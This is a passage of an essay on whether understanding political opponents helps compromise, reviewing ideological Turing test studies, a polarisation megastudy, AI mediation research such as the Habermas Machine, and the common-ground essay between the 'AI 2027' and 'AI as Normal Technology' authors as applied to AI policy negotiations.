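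The ideological Turing test is a better guide for negotiating than steelmanning. One reader of Davis's post made this point about political blocs, arguing that a negotiator can persuade their members only by knowing what they want and how they think. A negotiator who can imitate the open-source camp will expect it to object to any clause that requires permission, however generous the rest of the bill is. Steelmanning can still help the negotiator come up with new terms, as long as the other side gets to say whether it wants them.

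Even someone who can imitate the other side perfectly may not know what it would settle for. The ideological Turing test covers beliefs and reasons, but a deal also depends on how much each side would give up, and negotiators have good reason to keep that to themselves.

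## Does understanding opponents make people readier to compromise?

Someone can describe an opponent's reasons accurately and still dislike the opponent, and people also turn down offers from opponents they like. Experiments on political hostility mostly measure liking, often by asking people to rate the other side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A few measure understanding, but hardly any test whether people will accept a particular deal that requires them to give something up, as the AI camps would have to.

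### Performance on ideological Turing tests

Opponents don't always understand each other. According to Econlib, in 1972 Robyn Dawes and two colleagues asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that typical hawks and doves would endorse. Each side rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own members had written.

If understanding makes people milder, those who pass an ideological Turing test should think better of the other side. Brand and colleagues tested this on Brexit and veganism. On Brexit, the difference was tiny. 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. But that gap appeared only when a pass required judges to agree outright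 with an imitated reason. When a pass was based on comparing imitations with genuine reasons, the figures were 58% and 56%.

The larger gap may reflect differences between the vegans and non-vegans who took the test. Vegans passed much less often by the first standard, and they may also have been quicker to call the other side immoral, since many object to eating animals on moral grounds. Writing the imitations can't have caused the difference, because participants rated their opponents first.

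Gamba and colleagues used the test to change attitudes. They randomly assigned 203 students to argue for or against their own view on a divisive issue, such as abortion law. Some wrote statements alone, while others prepared for 25 minutes and then debated another student in an anonymous chat. All the students knew that judges would later pick the best arguments and try to spot who was arguing against their own view.

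Right after writing for the other side of an issue, about 60% of students felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them on it. About two weeks later, only 38% still felt warmer than they had at the start. Among students who had debated from the other side, about 45% felt warmer at first and close to half did at the follow-up. Students' opinions on the issue also shifted. On a five-point scale, the writers' opinions had moved by 0.91 points immediately and 0.73 at the follow-up. The debaters' had moved by 0.61 and then 0.50.

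Gamba and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that debate makes the warmth last. The writing groups had only 50 students, all of whom took part after the debates had finished, in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election. Students who debated for their own side also warmed somewhat, and the study found no reliable difference between them and those who switched sides, so talking to an opponent may have mattered more than arguing the opponent's case.

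Students who convinced the judges did not warm to their opponents detectably more than students who failed to. The shift in opinion may matter more for compromise, since someone who has moved towards the middle has less to give up. Advocacy groups could also be wary of the exercise, because their negotiators might come back with more moderate views than the members they represent.

### Perspective-taking and the trial of 25 treatments

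Perspective-taking usually means imagining an opponent's experiences. Gamba and colleagues cite a field study in which it lastingly reduced prejudice, but also research in which it backfired. Exercises meant to produce compassion can strengthen people's bonds with their own side, and some have increased hostility between parties.

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of methods. The researchers tested 25 of the 252 ideas submitted by academics and campaigners, in an online study of 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They scored animosity by combining a feeling thermometer with how little people gave a supporter of the other party when dividing 50 cents. People who received no treatment averaged 68 out of 100 for animosity.

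| Treatment | Fall in animosity, in points |
|---|---|
| Video of people with opposed politics getting on well | 10.5 |
| Text saying that most people in both parties are tired of polarisation | 10.2 |
| Average of all 25 treatments | 5.0 |
| Survey results showing how much the parties' views overlap | 3.4 |
| Chatbot correcting guesses about each party's policies | 3.3 |
| Story of a personal harm that led an opponent to a political view | 2.1 |
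| Imagining one's own views after a different upbringing | 1.8 |

The last two treatments were the closest to perspective-taking, and they had little effect. The video had a much larger effect even though it didn't explain anyone's reasons for a policy, so people can come to like their opponents more without understanding them much better.

The effects had faded two weeks later, when Voelkel and colleagues followed up ten treatments, including the seven strongest. Six still had a detectable effect on animosity, and on average about a third of the original effect remained.

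Liking opponents more also did not reliably change other attitudes. While 23 of the 25 treatments reduced animosity, only six reduced opposition to cooperation between the parties. Treatments with larger effects on animosity tended to have larger effects on cooperation, with a correlation of 0.60. But the cooperation measure covered such things as whether people would like representatives of both parties to work together, which respondents could support without giving anything up. Even without treatment, opposition averaged only 21 out of 100. In Broockman, Kalla and Westwood's trust games, warmer feelings did not increase support for bipartisanship.

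Three treatments that reduced animosity, including the text about people being tired of polarisation, increased support for undemocratic practices such as refusing to accept a lost election. The 98 academics and 51 practitioners who forecast the results expected treatments that reduced animosity to reduce support for political violence as well. They predicted a correlation of about 0.5, but the actual correlation was roughly zero.

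### Correcting false beliefs

Correcting a false belief seems to work best on attitudes that depend on it. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, a 2025 paper on simulating partisans, describes earlier research in which partisans overestimated how willing their opponents were to subvert democracy. People who expect the other side to break democratic rules have a reason to break them first. In the large trial, one treatment asked people how many of their opponents supported undemocratic actions, then showed them that few did. This reduced their own support for such actions by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. But across the treatments that reduced this support, only 7% of the effect remained after two weeks.

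In AI policy, the most useful corrections would be to beliefs that a deal depends on. An open-source developer who thinks Anthropic wants to ban open weights could learn that Dario Amodei has said otherwise. The developer might still doubt that Anthropic will hold to this position, since Amodei's statement doesn't settle what the company will do. Nobody appears to have measured what the AI camps believe about each other, so it's hard to know which corrections they need.

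### AI as a mediator

Some mediators talk privately with each side and then propose a text that both might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained language models at Google DeepMind to do this. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The procedure has five steps:

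1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these rankings as votes to select the best drafts.
4. The members rank the selected drafts and privately criticise the winner.
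5. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the members rank those.

In one experiment, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

Tessler and colleagues also found that groups became less divided. The margin between those who agreed and those who disagreed with a position grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. The margin did not change when people only read each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions shifted similarly when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so private consultation may matter more than the AI.

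The system worked less well where opinions were probably most fixed. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, views shifted on several issues but not on Brexit. The AI camps may behave more like the two sides on Brexit, since their members have argued for years and often work for the cause. Tessler and colleagues surveyed people only shortly before and after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

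Endorsing a statement is also much easier than accepting a deal. Participants gave up nothing, and some may have endorsed a statement because it described their disagreement fairly. A system that looks for wording everyone likes could produce the vague principles that Stix and Maas consider the worst kind of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer deliberation towards consensus.

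*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,850 Germans, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. That would be a serious problem in talks about AI policy, where some participants distrust the companies that build the AI mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that such a mediator may predict people's preferences less accurately if they write in non-standard English. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. This would save effort, but the people represented might learn little about each other.

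### Chatbots that play the opponent

Other researchers have used chatbots in place of human opponents. For *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a Republican about environmental policy. Others discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. The researchers measured warmth immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. The final sample had 198 people in the Republican chatbot group, compared with 244 and 237 in the others. If the groups began at similar sizes, the researchers excluded more people from the Republican chatbot group, perhaps including some who had disliked the conversation.

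*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that defied partisan stereotypes. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with participants on an issue, they felt warmer towards that party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, polarisation also fell, but mainly because they felt less warm towards their own side. Feeling less warm towards their own side could harm negotiations, since leaders may find it harder to deliver a deal when their supporters trust them less.

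These conversations can improve understanding only if the chatbot resembles real opponents. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions about Democrats and Republicans with real survey answers. Nearly all the models exaggerated the differences between the parties more than human predictors did. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) simulated over 1,000 people who had discussed the 2024 American election online. The simulations overused partisan hashtags and were too hostile.

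Newer models may be more accurate, but nobody appears to have tested how well any model imitates a camp in the AI policy debate. A negotiator who wanted to rehearse with a chatbot playing an open-source developer could first give it an ideological Turing test, judged by real developers.

Conversations between real people also have limits. According to *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026), earlier studies suggest that talking across party lines helps most when people discuss neutral or shared topics. Negotiators can start with such topics, but they eventually have to discuss the bill they disagree about.

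### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, two widely read publications gave very different accounts of AI's future. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that change would be gradual. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote "AI 2027" published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Much of the essay concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

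| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | The "AI 2027" authors' median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon |
| Its effects | AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within a decade | Whether developers could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
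| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this would show about AI's ability to do real jobs |
| Control | Nobody has solved the alignment of AI with human values, and current AI should not run critical systems | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether such progress would speed up or meet practical obstacles |

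They also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine frontier models, governments should build more technical expertise, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection. California had adopted some of these policies in SB 53 six weeks earlier, but not the audits.

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of "AI 2027" and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini, who had written neither of the April publications, drafted the essay from conversations there, at The Curve and elsewhere. The others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views, much as Rapoport's first rule requires.

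Several other things made agreement easier. The essay dealt mainly with the next few years, while the deepest disagreements were about what would happen after that. It defined "strong AGI", a term that had caused confusion. Nobody had to give up money, votes or a state law, and the five wrote on their own behalf. The discussions don't seem to have changed anyone's forecast much. The "AI 2027" authors had moved their forecasts later since April, but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

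The essay also did not bring together the camps fighting over preemption. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is near, but they are not accelerationists, and no one from Andreessen's firm or an open-source company took part.

Few comparable exercises on AI risk exist from 2025 and 2026. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, proposes two goals that could make polarised debates more productive. The first is for people to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and the second is for rival powers to remain stable enough to make that possible. But this is one research team's proposal, not an agreement negotiated by opposing camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project remains the most thorough structured debate on AI risk, and nobody appears to have published a scored ideological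 Turing test on the subject.

### When understanding does not help

Understanding opponents can show that a conflict is real. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind "AI 2027", disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that society can control AI without solving alignment and that it can give "speculative" risks a lower priority. These disagreements matter for legislation because someone who accepts both claims has less reason to support costly rules against the loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground with "AI 2027" is hard to find.

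Understanding the other side better can also undo an agreement. For example, an ethics researcher and a safety advocate who both support a bill for compulsory tests might discover that they want different systems tested. It would probably be better for them to find out before the bill passes, but the bill could still lose a supporter as a result.

Understanding the other side can help a camp win as well as negotiate. For example, opponents of the Cruz–Blackburn compromise could point Marsha Blackburn to the clause that threatened the protections she cared about. Their warning was accurate, so she had good reason to reject the compromise, and understanding her may have helped them prevent it.

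But wanting to win doesn't necessarily make people more hostile. Voelkel and colleagues had some people read that empathy with political opponents would make their own side more persuasive. Of the 25 treatments tested, this was the sixth most effective at reducing animosity, well ahead of those that explained where opponents' views came from.

Understanding opponents can't create a deal when the two sides' interests leave no room for one. Suppose a restriction on releasing weights benefits safety advocates by 3 units and harms an open-model company by 5. Even if safety advocates gave the company their entire gain, it would still lose 2. Understanding could help if it revealed a less harmful rule. For example, the company might object mainly to delays, so a test with a firm deadline might harm it by only 2. If the test were still worth 3 to safety advocates, they could offer the company something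 worth 2.5, and both would gain.

A compromise also needs someone who can carry it out. Dean Ball and the reader who asked him for a well-funded American testing institute understood each other well enough, but neither could make Congress provide the money.
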